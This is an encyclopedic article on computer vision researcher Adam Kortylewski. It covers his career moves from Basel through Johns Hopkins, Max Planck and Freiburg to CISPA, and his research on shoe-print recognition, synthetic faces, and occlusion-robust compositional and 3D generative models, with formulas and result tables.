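# Adam Kortylewski: career and research on robust computer vision

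## Career, positions and stated views

Adam Kortylewski is a computer vision researcher who studies why image-recognition systems fail under conditions missing from their training data and builds models meant to fail less often. Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images, such as which objects are present, where they are, and which way they face. Since November 2025, Kortylewski has been tenure-track faculty at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a research center in the German state of Saarland. He leads the Generative Intelligence Lab there.

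In *Our New Faculty*, an interview on CISPA's website (Koltermann, 2026), Kortylewski said he moved there for long-term research freedom, resources, and the large number of colleagues in both machine learning and cybersecurity. The terms of his post are probably those in CISPA's call for applications from the same period, *Tenure-Track Faculty in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (f/m/d) 2025/2026*, which offers base funding for three full-time researchers and, after a successful evaluation, a position equivalent to an endowed full professorship. Some recent papers give an older affiliation. *CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026), a test of video-generating models from May 2026, lists him at the University of Freiburg, but the German Research Foundation (DFG) now lists him at CISPA.

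### From Basel to Saarland

Kortylewski comes from Germany and trained in Switzerland. He is listed as the researcher on the University of Basel project *Next generation of automatic pattern recognition systems for forensic shoe track applications*, which ran from June 2012 to May 2014. A follow-up project at the university, *FAST Matching Service*, ran from July 2014 to November 2015. Both projects developed software for searching shoe prints from crime scenes, with the company forensity ag as a partner. Kortylewski's doctoral thesis, *Model-based Image Analysis for Forensic Shoe Print Recognition* (2017), addressed the same problem. The faculty approved it on 20 June 2017.

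Thomas Vetter supervised the thesis, and Charless Fowlkes of the University of California, Irvine, was the second examiner. Vetter is best known for the 3D morphable face model, a statistical model, learned from 3D scans, that generates faces from adjustable shape and color parameters. A program can reconstruct a face from a photograph by adjusting these parameters until the generated face matches the one in the picture. Much of Kortylewski's later work applies that procedure to cars and other everyday objects. He stayed in Basel as a postdoctoral researcher, and in 2018 and 2019 he published studies with Vetter, Bernhard Egger and others on how biased training data affect face recognition.

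He then spent three years at Johns Hopkins University with Alan Yuille, according to the biography printed with the abstract of his talk *Generative Computer Vision*. The stay probably fell between 2019, when he first published with Yuille, and February 2022, when his next appointment began. CompositionalNets, a model for recognizing partly hidden objects, and NeMo, which estimates an object's orientation in space, date from this period. Angtian Wang, the first author on NeMo, remained a regular co-author for years afterward.

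The Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken appointed Kortylewski as a research group leader in February 2022, and the University of Freiburg did the same in July 2022; he held both posts concurrently. His main senior collaborator at Max Planck was Christian Theobalt. Leonhard Sommer joined the group as a doctoral student in May 2023 and Olaf Dünkel in October 2023, and both later led papers on 3D object models and on testing. Artur Jesslen was also a frequent co-author in these years. To build a community around its subject, the group organized three workshops at the 2022 European Conference on Computer Vision, on out-of-distribution generalization, cross-dataset generalization and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs deliberately altered to fool a model), and held further editions in later years.

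Kortylewski's co-authors changed less between these periods than his employers did. ML Anthology's *Kortylewski, Adam*, an index of machine learning papers, has 57 entries from 2018 to 2026. Yuille co-authored 40 of them, and 20 of those appeared in 2023 or later, after Kortylewski had moved to Germany. Theobalt co-authored nine, several of which concern rendering human bodies rather than recognition, and Vetter co-authored four. The balance has started to shift. In 2025, there were five entries with Theobalt and two with Yuille. These repeated collaborations matter for judging the research because a fairly small group has both proposed the central idea and run many of the tests of it.

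The Freiburg post came with an Emmy Noether grant, one of the most prestigious awards for early-career researchers in Germany. Under this DFG programme, researchers lead an independent junior group for six years to qualify for a professorship. Applicants normally need at least two years of postdoctoral experience, substantial international research experience, and a doctorate no more than four years old. The programme also aims to attract researchers from abroad, including those returning to Germany.

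Kortylewski's group put the award at 1.6 million euros in December 2021, while the University of Freiburg put it at more than 1.7 million in *Emmy Noether Funding for Adam Kortylewski* (2022). The project began on 1 July 2022 with three years of funding and the option of three more. Koltermann says the support ends in 2028, which is the full six years, and the DFG lists the project as current under the CISPA address.

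Kortylewski has compared the research cultures he has worked in. He told Koltermann that people in the United States were willing to take risks and change direction quickly, that Switzerland had excellent funding, smaller teams and close ties to industry, and that Germany protects researchers from constant pressure to win the next grant. He described this protection as necessary for ideas that take years to mature, and the idea behind his own grant is one of them.

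### A car behind a tree

Researchers use the term partial occlusion when one object hides part of another, such as a tree hiding the front half of a parked car. A person still sees a car and can point to roughly where the hidden headlights must be.

Most recognition software uses a discriminative model, which is trained to map an image directly to a label. It estimates P(car | image), the probability that the label is "car" given the pixels. A neural network first turns the photograph into a feature map, a grid with one vector of numbers for each location. One vector may indicate something like a wheel, and another may indicate bark. Later layers combine the whole grid into a single answer, so both the wheel and the bark affect the answer. If nearly all the training photographs showed cars in full view, training did not teach the network to discount the bark.

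The tree is a nuisance factor, something that changes an image without changing what the object is. Other examples are fog, an unusual camera angle and an unfamiliar background. Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness is how well a model keeps working on inputs that differ from its training data. In Kortylewski's research, those differences are mostly nuisance factors.

Collecting more photographs of cars partly hidden by trees helps, but the number of combinations grows very fast. If a car is divided into ten parts, each either visible or hidden, there are 2^10 = 1,024 patterns of occlusion, even before varying the weather, the camera angle or the occluding object. Yuille likewise argues in lecture slides presenting the joint work that occluders vary so much in shape and texture that the complexity is exponential, and that a vision system has to generalize to cases that no training set covers.

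A generative model works in the other direction. It is a model of how the data, either the image or features computed from it, come about. Instead of P(car | image) it estimates P(image | car), the probability of seeing this image if a car is there. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(car | image) ∝ P(image | car) × P(car)

The last term is how common cars are to begin with, and the symbol ∝ means "proportional to". To classify an image, a program computes the right-hand side for each candidate label and picks the largest. A generative model helps in the case of the tree because it can predict what should appear at each location, such as a wheel or a side window. Where the prediction fails badly, the program can attribute that location to some other object in front and classify the image from the visible wheel and window. A discriminative model could in principle learn to do something similar,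 but its structure doesn't require it.

Generative models of images are much older than deep learning. Their well-known weakness is that a model of raw pixels must account for every reflection on a painted surface. In his slides, Yuille proposes bringing generative models back but having them generate a network's features instead of pixels. Features are easier to model and already leave out much of the unimportant detail. Nearly all of Kortylewski's work on object recognition since 2019 takes this approach. The resulting systems are hybrids, with a generative model built on features from a conventionally trained network. If those features are poor in fog, the generative model has to work with poor evidence.

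Analysis by synthesis turns a generative model into a procedure for interpreting a picture. It means interpreting an image by finding the scene description that best reproduces it. For the parked car, the procedure is a loop:

1. Guess a description of the scene, for instance a car seen from the side at a certain distance.
2. Render it, which here means computing the features that such a car would produce at each location.
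3. Compare the rendered features with those of the actual photograph. Perhaps the rear wheel sits too far to the left, and the front half does not match at all.
4. Correct the description. Turn the car a few degrees, shift it, mark the front half as hidden, and go back to the second step.

The loop stops when no small correction improves the match. The program looks for the description θ that minimizes the difference between F, the features of the photograph, and R(θ), the rendered features. The result contains more information than a label, since θ can include the car's position and rotation, and the comparison shows which parts are hidden. The loop takes more computation than a discriminative model because it needs many renderings for one image, while a discriminative model needs one pass through the network. The loop can also get stuck if the first guess has the car facing the wrong way,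 because every small correction may then make the match worse, even though a much better description exists far from that guess.

### The plan of the Freiburg project

The Emmy Noether project aimed to build this procedure into deep networks. The funder's public record of the project, DFG's *Robust Computer Vision through Neural Analysis-by-Synthesis with 3D-aware Compositional Network Architectures*, describes deep learning as performing well in familiar scenarios but becoming unreliable when objects are partly hidden, in an unfamiliar pose or photographed in bad weather. It sets three goals.

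Vision systems should use 3D-aware representations. Most process an image as a flat pattern, so they have to learn a car seen from above and a car seen from the side separately, as unrelated patterns. A system that stores the car's shape once, in three dimensions, can compute how it would look from an angle that no training photograph covers.

They should also be compositional. A compositional model represents objects as parts in an expected spatial arrangement, and scenes as arrangements of objects. When the tree covers the hood, the model can't use the hood part but can still use the others.

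The remaining goal is consistency across tasks. Vision systems usually use separate networks to name an object, estimate its pose and trace its outline. Each answer can be ambiguous in a poor photograph, and the answers can contradict each other. The project proposed using a single generative model for all three tasks, so that an uncertain outline and an uncertain pose constrain each other. Kortylewski told the University of Freiburg in 2022 that the aim was to make vision a reliable component of artificial intelligence, and named self-driving cars and autonomous industrial robots as uses.

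### The central hypothesis

The project is based on a broader claim that Kortylewski has repeated for years in much the same words. In the abstract of a March 2023 talk for the TrustML Young Scientist Seminar, he described as his "working hypothesis" that vision systems need a causal 3D understanding of images and should get it by following an analysis-by-synthesis approach. An early website of his group at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, with news from 2022, has the same hypothesis almost word for word. According to the website, current systems are brittle because they process images mostly in 2D.

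The hypothesis combines several ideas that could succeed or fail separately. CompositionalNets, for example, are generative but not 3D, and a model can use 3D shapes yet still classify in a single pass, without repeatedly rendering and comparing images. "Causal" is the least settled term, and the abstract does not define it. A natural reading is that an image is the effect of several causes (the object's shape, its pose, the light, anything in front of it), and that a good model represents these separately, so that moving a tree in front of a car does not change how the model represents the car. Begiristain and colleagues came closer to a measurable version in 2026, for models that predict how a video continues. They kept the type of physical event fixed, such as an object rolling off an edge, changed the camera viewpoint, the scene, the kind of object or its appearance, and measured how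 much the quality of the predictions varied.

The talk abstract describes generative neural networks as "vastly superior to traditional models" in robustness and learning efficiency. Even if that is right, it would show that the approach helps, but not that vision systems "need" it, which is a stronger claim. If a conventional network matched people on hidden objects, strange poses and bad weather simply because it had seen enough data, that would count heavily against the hypothesis, even if all of Kortylewski's own experiments held up.

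On a later website, with news up to April 2024, the group at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics goes further than the talk did and makes its claim about AI in general, not only vision. It describes the main limitation of current AI as the lack of a "causal generative understanding of our world" and writes, "We believe that this deficiency is the root cause" of three open problems: the need for large-scale human supervision, poor interpretability and poor robustness. The group gave no argument for this there, but its reasoning might be that a model that learns by reproducing images needs fewer human labels, because its output can be checked against the image, and that a person can inspect an answer made up of parts and a pose.

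In early 2024, the group already had experiments supporting the robustness part of the root-cause claim, but the interpretability part was closer to an expectation than a finding. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (Pham, Schiele and colleagues, 2025), a paper on explainable 3D classifiers that Kortylewski co-wrote, later stated that nobody had yet studied the interpretability of 3D-aware classifiers. It also states that networks in high-stakes applications need both robustness and interpretability "to ensure their safety".

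### Views on AI and its risks

Kortylewski made his fullest public remarks on AI beyond his own research in the CISPA interview of 29 January 2026. He told Koltermann that AI can speed up scientific discovery, widen access to knowledge and take over monotonous or dangerous work. The problems he listed were biases in data, decisions that are hard to interpret, manipulability and misuse. "AI should support human judgment, not replace it," he said, and he called for "frameworks where humans retain control over powerful but imperfect systems." He did not say whether he meant technical designs, working procedures or laws. In his published statements, he discusses the reliability of AI systems and human control over them, but takes no position on catastrophic risk from AI, alignment or particular regulation.

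He also said in the interview that everyday research shows "how far AI still is from human-level visual intelligence." His earlier statements also compare AI with people. The 2023 abstract, for example, highlights failures in conditions that "would not fool a human observer".

Kortylewski's use of computer security vocabulary in the interview is newer. It fits his new employer, although his group's Max Planck website had already named security as one of its fields. He said he takes from that discipline the habit of viewing AI as a fallible and vulnerable system, and that he studies how visual representations can be manipulated as well as how they fail. The meaning of "generative" has also shifted. In the Freiburg project it meant a model of how an object gives rise to a network's features. In 2026 Kortylewski spoke of AI models that produce images themselves, and his CISPA lab's stated goal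 is to understand the interplay between image generation and image understanding. Such an image generator need not contain any explicit 3D object, so its success would not by itself confirm the older hypothesis.

He has published on most of the problems he listed. The face studies at Basel examined data bias, and the paper by Pham and colleagues deals with hard-to-interpret decisions. On manipulability, ML Anthology lists a 2020 paper on attacking image classifiers with patches of texture and a 2022 paper that used simulated faces to search for failures in face recognition. None of the 57 titles is about misuse.

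## Shoe prints and synthetic faces at Basel

Vetter's group at Basel was known for its models of faces, but Kortylewski wrote his thesis on matching shoe prints from crime scenes to soles in a reference database. Investigators photograph the print or lift it from the floor with a sticky gel foil, then search the database by hand, which takes a lot of time.

In the thesis, Kortylewski treats this as a general vision problem in a well-defined setting. The tread deforms as the wearer moves, and the contrast of the print depends on the floor and on what was on the shoe. Parts are often missing because the shoe did not touch the floor there, carried too little dirt, or landed on another object. He counts all of these as partial occlusion. Lines and textures in the floor can look like tread, and some reference prints come from worn shoes. Lighting hardly matters, unlike in most photographs, because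 a print is flat.

Kortylewski had only one reference image per sole. A discriminative model normally needs many examples of each class, so he built a generative model of each sole from its single image. The thesis gives the lack of training data as the reason for this choice, and in this first project he was not yet making a claim about what vision needs.

### Building a sole from small filters

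The starting point was the Active Basis Model, which Ying Nian Wu and others published in 2010. It describes a pattern as a set of small filters, each of which responds strongly to edges in a particular direction. The program tries filters at every position and angle on the reference image and keeps the one with the strongest response. It discards the candidates that overlap with that filter, keeps the next strongest, and continues until the responses fall below a threshold. The result looks like a sketch of the sole in short strokes. Each stroke may then shift slightly, by two pixels in most of the experiments, which is one millimeter on the floor.

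To compare the sketch with a crime-scene image, the program slides and rotates it over the image and adds up the evidence from all strokes at each placement. For one stroke with filter response f, the evidence is the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator p is the probability of that response if tread is there, and the denominator q is its probability if there is only floor. Kortylewski estimated q from pictures of surfaces on which prints commonly turn up. In the Active Basis Model, the ratio has a simple form:

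log(p/q) = λf − log Z

Here λ sets how strongly the model favors clear edges, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A clear edge raises the total, while a missing edge (f = 0) lowers it by log Z.

That penalty causes trouble with incomplete prints. One print in the thesis shows the toe and the heel but nothing in between. Every stroke in the middle counts against the correct placement, and the original model settled on a wrong one. Kortylewski therefore gave each stroke a variable that marks it as visible or hidden. If both are equally likely beforehand, the best choice is to mark a stroke as hidden whenever the floor explains the response better. Apart from a constant, the stroke then contributes

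max(0, λf − log Z)

so a missing stroke no longer counts against the placement. With this change the model found the right position. Kortylewski later put a similar competition between object and background inside neural networks.

Treating every stroke separately is still unrealistic, because a gap in a print usually covers a whole area. Strokes that shift independently also break up the pattern if they can move far. Kortylewski therefore used a compositional model, whose parts the program learns from the reference image. The program cuts out random patches and builds a small Active Basis Model from them. It then finds other places on the sole where the model fits, cuts out new patches there and rebuilds the model. It repeats this until the model specializes in one element of the tread, such as a ridge. It starts the next model in areas that the earlier ones fit badly, and stops when a new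 model is no longer the best fit for any area. For one sole, four learned parts replaced a hand-designed grid of 300 squares, which cut memory use by a factor of about 75.

The same procedure then joins parts into larger parts, layer by layer, until it finds no further combinations. All strokes in a group can move together and share one visibility variable, so the program uses the group's combined evidence to decide whether an area is hidden. However, the learning procedure looks for elements that repeat, so it poorly represents details that occur only once, such as a trademark in the middle of the sole, which an examiner might find the most useful.

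### Results on crime-scene prints

Kortylewski and his partners, including the state criminal police offices of Bavaria and Lower Saxony, assembled a public test database called FID-300. It has 1,175 reference prints and 300 prints from real crime scenes, about 20 of them in snow. In his thesis, Kortylewski describes it as the first public database with real forensic prints.

Kortylewski also reimplemented four methods from other groups. Two of them compare whole images using Fourier transforms, and their developers had reported excellent results on artificially distorted reference prints. On the real prints, both did hardly better than chance. This is an early example in his work of a system that does well on test images similar to those it was designed for but fails on others.

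All versions of the Active Basis Model ranked the references better than the earlier methods did, placing the correct sole first for 15–20% of the prints, compared with practically none before. The visibility variables generally helped, but made little difference with a second type of filter that responds to spots instead of directed edges. With those filters, the background model was too weak to account for a structured floor, so the program had little basis for marking anything as hidden.

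Kortylewski and Vetter first presented the learned hierarchy in a 2016 conference paper, *Probabilistic Compositional Active Basis Models for Robust Pattern Recognition*. They reported that it beat the best earlier method by about 15% from the top 3% of the ranked list (roughly the first 35 references) onward.

At this level of accuracy, the method can shorten an examiner's search but cannot identify a shoe on its own. The researchers also made the task easier by cropping the crime-scene images and turning them roughly upright by hand. The results favor a generative model that explicitly accounts for occlusion over older hand-designed techniques, but they are limited evidence for the central hypothesis because none of the competing methods was a trained neural network.

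### Faces with known pose and lighting

In the face studies, Kortylewski and his colleagues used a generative model for a different purpose: to produce test and training images for discriminative networks. The 3D morphable face model goes back to Volker Blanz and Vetter in 1999. The version they used, the Basel Face Model 2017, comes from 200 scans of neutral faces, plus 160 examples of how expressions deform a face. A new face is the average face plus a weighted sum of the main ways in which the scanned faces differ:

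shape = average shape + α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + α₁₉₉s₁₉₉

Each s is one such direction of variation, and each weight α sets how far to go along it. There are 199 directions, the most that 200 scans can provide. A second, similar sum gives the skin color. Random weights produce a new artificial person, whose identity stays the same as long as the weights are fixed. The program then sets the head's orientation, the lighting and the background separately, and renders the picture.

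Kortylewski also co-authored the 2020 survey *3D Morphable Face Models – Past, Present and Future*. Bernhard Egger led it, and the other co-authors included Blanz, Vetter and Kortylewski's later collaborator Theobalt.

The separate controls allow experiments that are not possible with photographs from the web. Nobody has reliable pose and lighting labels for hundreds of thousands of web photographs. If a network fails on profile views, the cause may be its design or a lack of profiles in the training data. With generated faces, a researcher can remove the profile views and change nothing else.

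Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues (2017) did this with two well-known networks, AlexNet (2012) and the deeper VGG-16 (2014), in *Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems*. They trained each network from scratch to tell 30 artificial people apart, using images that showed only some head angles. They then tested it on the whole range, from one profile (−90°) through the frontal view (0°) to the other profile (90°).

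| Head angles in training | AlexNet, correct | VGG-16, correct |
|---|---|---|
| −45° to 45° | 77.6% | 85.9% |
| −90° to 0° | 81.8% | 86.9% |
| Only −45° and 45° | 51.8% | 70.5% |
| Only −45°, 0° and 45° | 69.3% | 81.9% |

Both networks did well on the angles used in training and much worse outside that range. VGG-16 handled the angles in between better. With three training angles, it recognized every face between −45° and 45°, while AlexNet still made errors between the three. Lighting was much less of a problem. After training on frontal faces lit from one side only, AlexNet reached 95.6% accuracy and VGG-16 93.7% across all light directions. However, the generator did not produce hard shadows, which probably made that test easier.

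In the experiment most important for Kortylewski's later argument, the training data covered every angle, but half of the people appeared only at angles from −90° to 0° and the other half only from 0° to 90°. A system that separates a person's identity from the direction of the head could learn from the second group how faces change when they turn to the other side, and apply that to the first. Both networks did only slightly better than when nobody in the training data had turned to that side. Penalizing large network weights, a standard way to discourage memorization, hardly helped.

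A 3D model has this separation built in, so the result supports the idea behind the hypothesis. But 30 people is a very small sample for learning how heads in general look when they turn. Kortylewski and colleagues wrote that their findings needed confirmation on datasets with millions of identities. They repeated two of the other experiments with photographs of 30 real people and found similar patterns, but called this more a proof of concept than evidence that all the findings carry over to real photographs. The lighting result also counts against that idea, because the networks coped with unseen lighting without an explicit model of it.

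### Training on artificial people

Kortylewski, Schneider and colleagues next used the generator to repair the training data. In *Training Deep Face Recognition Systems with Synthetic Data* (2018), they generated one million images of 10,000 artificial people, with head angles spread evenly from profile to profile. They trained a FaceNet-type network on these images and then fine-tuned it, continuing the training on real photographs from Casia WebFace, a collection of about 455,000 pictures of some 10,500 people.

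The network's task was to decide whether two pictures show the same person. The tests were Multi-PIE, which consists of studio photographs, LFW, which consists of everyday photographs, and the harder IJB-A. A 2019 paper by Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Reducing the Damage of Dataset Bias to Face Recognition*, gives these scores:

| Training data | Multi-PIE | LFW | IJB-A |
|---|---|---|---|
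| Synthetic only | 88.9% | 80.1% | 62.5% |
| All real photographs | 91.2% | 94.1% | 86.8% |
| Synthetic, then all real | 93.3% | 95.8% | 90.6% |
| A quarter of the real photographs | 83.6% | 89.1% | 71.3% |
| Synthetic, then a quarter of the real | 91.3% | 93.6% | 85.0% |

The first two columns give accuracy. The IJB-A column gives the share of matching pairs that the system accepts at a threshold where it also accepts 10% of non-matching pairs. That threshold would be far too lenient for a security check.

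The paper's main finding, based on the last row of the table, is that synthetic faces reduce the need for real data by 75% at competitive accuracy. With a quarter of the photographs, the network matched the one trained on the full real dataset on Multi-PIE and did slightly worse on the two harder tests. To beat it on all three, the researchers needed 200,000 photographs in the 2018 study, or a little under half.

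The wide range of head angles seems to account for much of the benefit. When Kortylewski and colleagues limited the synthetic heads to 35° on either side, the IJB-A score after fine-tuning on all the real photographs was 82.7%, lower than with no synthetic faces at all. This seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that pre-training had no observable negative effects. In *Can Synthetic Faces Undo the Damage of Dataset Bias To Face Recognition*, Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues (2018) tried the simpler method of mirroring and rotating the real photographs, but the IJB-A score stayed practically the same, at 86.7%. Neither operation can show a side of the face that the camera did not capture.

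These results complicate the earlier finding that networks cannot separate pose from identity. What the network learned about turned heads from artificial people in the first stage of training carried over to different, real people in the second. The most likely explanation is the larger number of people, 10,000 instead of 30. If so, an ordinary discriminative network can learn part of what is built into a 3D model, provided its training data is generated with one.

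These findings come from networks and datasets that were fairly small even for their time. Google's original FaceNet had trained on 200 million images, and none of the Basel studies tested whether synthetic faces still help at that size.

The 200 scans behind the Basel Face Model also limit the synthetic faces. The model leans toward young white faces and has no beards, glasses or scarves, and little fine skin texture. Sampling more people from it gives new mixtures of the same scans. When the researchers doubled the number of artificial people to 20,000, the accuracy of the network trained only on synthetic faces fell from 62.5% to 54.6% on IJB-A, although the score after fine-tuning rose from 90.6% to 92.4%. The studies mainly reduced bias related to head pose. They did not report accuracy by age or skin color, so their results don't establish whether a generator built from such a narrow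 group of faces made recognition more or less fair.

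## Recognizing partly hidden objects at Johns Hopkins

At Johns Hopkins, Kortylewski combined the occlusion model from his thesis with neural networks. In his first attempt, with Yuille and others in 2019, an ordinary network classified the photograph, and a separate compositional model took over only if the network's score fell below a threshold. The compositional model handled partial occlusion well, but it correctly classified only 92.1% of vehicles in full view, compared with 99.2% for the network VGG-16.

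In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) combined a convolutional neural network and a compositional model into one system, the CompositionalNet. They kept the layers of VGG-16 that compute the feature map and replaced the last layers, which turn the map into a label, with the compositional model.

### Parts, templates and occluders

The program scales every vector in the feature map to length 1 and groups the vectors from all training images into clusters. Vectors in the same cluster usually come from patches that look alike, such as the top of a bicycle wheel or the side of a school bus. Nobody labels these parts, since training uses only the class of each object. If μₖ is the center of cluster k, the probability of a feature vector f, given that this pattern is present, is proportional to

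exp(σ μₖ·f)

The dot product μₖ·f equals 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. With σ = 30, as used in the experiments, a drop from 1 to 0.9 makes f about 20 times less probable.

Each class has a template of which pattern to expect where. For a car seen from the side, the wheel patterns get high weights at the lower left and lower right. The probability of the feature vector at location p is a weighted sum over all patterns:

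P(f_p | car) = Σₖ α_{p,k} P(f_p | pattern k)

The weights α at each location add up to one. A flat template fits only one viewpoint, so each class has four templates. The program sorts the training images into four groups by how their patterns are arranged. For cars, bicycles and buses, these groups roughly matched viewing directions. They matched less well for airplanes, whose pose varies in several angles.

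The program uses five occluder models to represent anything that might stand in front of a target object. It learns them from photographs that contain none of the target objects. The models give the probability of each pattern but don't specify where it appears, because an occluder can be anywhere.

To score a template, the program compares the two explanations at every location and keeps the better one:

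score = Σ_p max(E_p, O_p)

In a longer journal version with the same main title, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) treat this score as a log-likelihood. E_p measures, on a logarithmic scale, how well the object template accounts for the feature vector at location p, and O_p measures how well the best occluder model accounts for it. The sum runs over all locations. Each class gets the score of its best template, and the method predicts the class with the highest score.

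Suppose a tree hides the front half of a car, and the feature map has only four locations. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Location | Visible there | E_p for "car" | E_p for "bus" | O_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front wheel | Bark | −9 | −5 | −3 |
| Hood | Leaves | −8 | −5 | −3 |
| Side window | Window | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Rear wheel | Wheel | −1 | −4 | −5 |

Without the occluder models, "car" scores −19 and "bus" −17, so the program wrongly chooses "bus". With them, "car" scores −3 − 3 − 1 − 1 = −8 and "bus" scores −3 − 3 − 3 − 4 = −13. The two hidden locations now add the same amount to both scores, so they no longer affect the choice. They also roughly show where the tree is.

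This is the visibility variable from the shoe-print model in a new setting, because max(E, O) equals O + max(0, E − O). The calculation takes a single pass through the network, unlike the analysis-by-synthesis loop.

### Results on vehicles

The first test used vehicles from PASCAL3D+, a collection of photographs labeled with each object's 3D pose. The researchers covered up to 80% of each vehicle with white boxes, noise, textures or cut-out objects. All models had trained only on vehicles in full view. The best CompositionalNet, which combines two layers of VGG-16, reached a mean accuracy of 95.4%, compared with 83.6% for VGG-16 itself. The two were about equally accurate on unoccluded vehicles, but when objects hid 60–80% of the vehicle, the CompositionalNet classified 88.4% correctly and VGG-16 62.2%.

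To get examples of real occlusion, the researchers cropped vehicles from MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. They trained both models in three ways: on unoccluded PASCAL3D+ images, on unoccluded MS-COCO images, and on MS-COCO images with artificial occluders pasted in.

| Training images | Model | In full view | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
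| PASCAL3D+ | VGG-16 | 97.8% | 86.8% | 79.1% | 60.3% | 81.0% |
| PASCAL3D+ | CompositionalNet | 98.5% | 93.8% | 87.6% | 79.5% | 89.9% |
| MS-COCO | VGG-16 | 99.1% | 88.7% | 78.8% | 63.0% | 82.4% |
| MS-COCO | CompositionalNet | 99.4% | 95.3% | 90.9% | 86.3% | 93.0% |
| MS-COCO, pasted occluders | VGG-16 | 99.3% | 92.3% | 89.9% | 80.8% | 90.6% |
| MS-COCO, pasted occluders | CompositionalNet | 99.4% | 95.8% | 91.8% | 90.4% | 94.4% |

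The heaviest occlusion level has only 73 test images, so the difference between 79.5% and 60.3% amounts to 14 images. The average gives each level equal weight, although 2,036 of the 3,183 test images show fully visible vehicles. Weighting each image equally would reduce the gap after training on PASCAL3D+ from 9 points to about 3. Weighting levels equally is reasonable in a test of occlusion, but it makes the average sensitive to those 73 images.

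Ordinary networks may simply need to see partly hidden objects during training, and the table largely supports this explanation for VGG-16. Training with pasted occluders raised its average accuracy from 82.4% to 90.6%, about three quarters of the way to the 93.0% of a CompositionalNet trained on MS-COCO without occlusion. At the heaviest level of occlusion, the remaining difference was four photographs.

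The journal version repeated the comparison using ResNeXt, a more modern network. ResNeXt reached 88.5% after training on unoccluded MS-COCO images and 94.1% when occluders were pasted into the training images. A CompositionalNet built on ResNeXt features reached 94.8% without occluded training images and 95.0% with them. The compositional design gave a clear advantage when the training images showed no occlusion, but a very small one when they did. This supports the claim that generative models learn robustness from less varied data, but it is much weaker evidence that vision systems need generative models.

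An experiment that removed one training objective gives better evidence that the generative part makes CompositionalNets robust to occlusion. These networks are normally trained both to classify images correctly and to assign high probability to the features of the training images. When Kortylewski and colleagues removed the second objective and left the architecture unchanged, mean accuracy under artificial occlusion fell from 94.1% to 84.4%, close to the 83.4% of an ordinary ResNeXt. Accuracy on unoccluded vehicles hardly changed.

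In their occlusion maps, CompositionalNets built on VGG-16 located occluders more accurately than those built on ResNeXt, but the best ResNeXt version classified real, partly hidden vehicles more accurately. The journal version plausibly attributes this to a stronger network's features changing little when part of an object is covered, which helps classification but makes the covered area harder to find. Part of the best CompositionalNet's robustness therefore probably comes from the ordinary network it is built on.

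Most of these experiments used cropped pictures of a few types of vehicle. The journal version also tested 25 to 100 classes from ImageNet, a much broader collection, with artificial occluders. With 100 classes and 60–80% of the object hidden, the better of two CompositionalNets classified 16.0% of images correctly, compared with 10.5% for a ResNeXt trained with blank squares over parts of the images. On unoccluded objects, the ResNeXt did better, with 97.1% correct compared with 94.2% for the CompositionalNet. Kortylewski and colleagues called the results very promising, but both models misclassified most of the heavily hidden objects.

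The scores are also old, as the newer of the two networks, ResNeXt, dates from 2017 and networks have improved a great deal since then. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?* (2024), Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues criticized earlier work in this area, including Kortylewski's, for comparing new methods with outdated networks on few classes and little real occlusion. The criticism about outdated networks applies more to the conference paper than to the journal version.

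Kassaw and colleagues built a test with 88,000 images of 23 classes, taken from videos with real occlusion, and had 20 people classify some of the images. Vision transformers, a newer type of network that weighs relations between all patches of an image, were only modestly less accurate than people. Because they have no explicit model of occluders, this result is evidence against the need for one. But when objects were seen through fences or leaves, accuracy fell much more for the networks than for people, especially for convolutional networks, the older type that includes VGG-16 and ResNeXt.

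### Finding hidden objects in a larger scene

A detector has to find an object in a larger scene and draw a box around it, whereas in a cropped picture the object is already in the center. Standard detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose boxes and then classify their contents, but the boxes often surround only the visible part of a partly hidden object, so the CompositionalNet's templates no longer line up with the image. When the researchers simply put a CompositionalNet classifier into Faster R-CNN, average precision on artificially occluded vehicles fell from 66.5% to about 60%. A detection counted as correct only if the class was right and the box overlapped enough with the true one.

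In *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) solved this by sliding the templates across the whole feature map. At each position, the model combines evidence from the visible parts to estimate the object's center and two opposite corners of its box. For example, if a tree hides the front of a car, a visible rear wheel can help locate the car's front edge.

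They also separated the object from its surroundings. Training photographs usually show airplanes against a blue sky, and a detector that relies on the sky may report an airplane where there is none. A setting, ω, controls how much the surroundings count, and the original CompositionalNet corresponds to ω = 0.5. At ω = 0.2, average precision on the artificially occluded vehicles rose to 81.3%. On unoccluded vehicles, the new detector reached 92.6%, compared with 98.0% for Faster R-CNN.

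On the most heavily hidden vehicles in MS-COCO, the detector scored 59.6%, compared with 24.6% for Faster R-CNN and 45.6% for a Faster R-CNN trained on images with pasted occluders. Training on occluded images therefore closed less of the gap in detection than in classification. The detector took 0.3 seconds per image.

### From flat templates to 3D meshes

Four flat templates per class only crudely approximate a 3D shape. *NeMo* (Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2021) replaced them with a neural mesh model, a 3D object shape whose surface points carry neural features instead of colors. In the simplest version, the shape is a box with about 1,100 surface points, and the same box represents every car.

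NeMo describes an object's pose by three rotation angles relative to the camera and finds them with the full analysis-by-synthesis loop. It first renders the mesh in 144 poses, evenly spread over the possible angles, and keeps the one that best matches the photograph's feature map. It then corrects the pose by gradient descent, calculating how a small change in each angle would affect the mismatch and turning the mesh to reduce it.

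If the object and background distributions have equal spread, and visible and hidden are equally likely beforehand, the mismatch for a pose m is

Σ_covered min(‖f_i − θ_i(m)‖², ‖f_i − β‖²) + Σ_uncovered ‖f_i − β‖²

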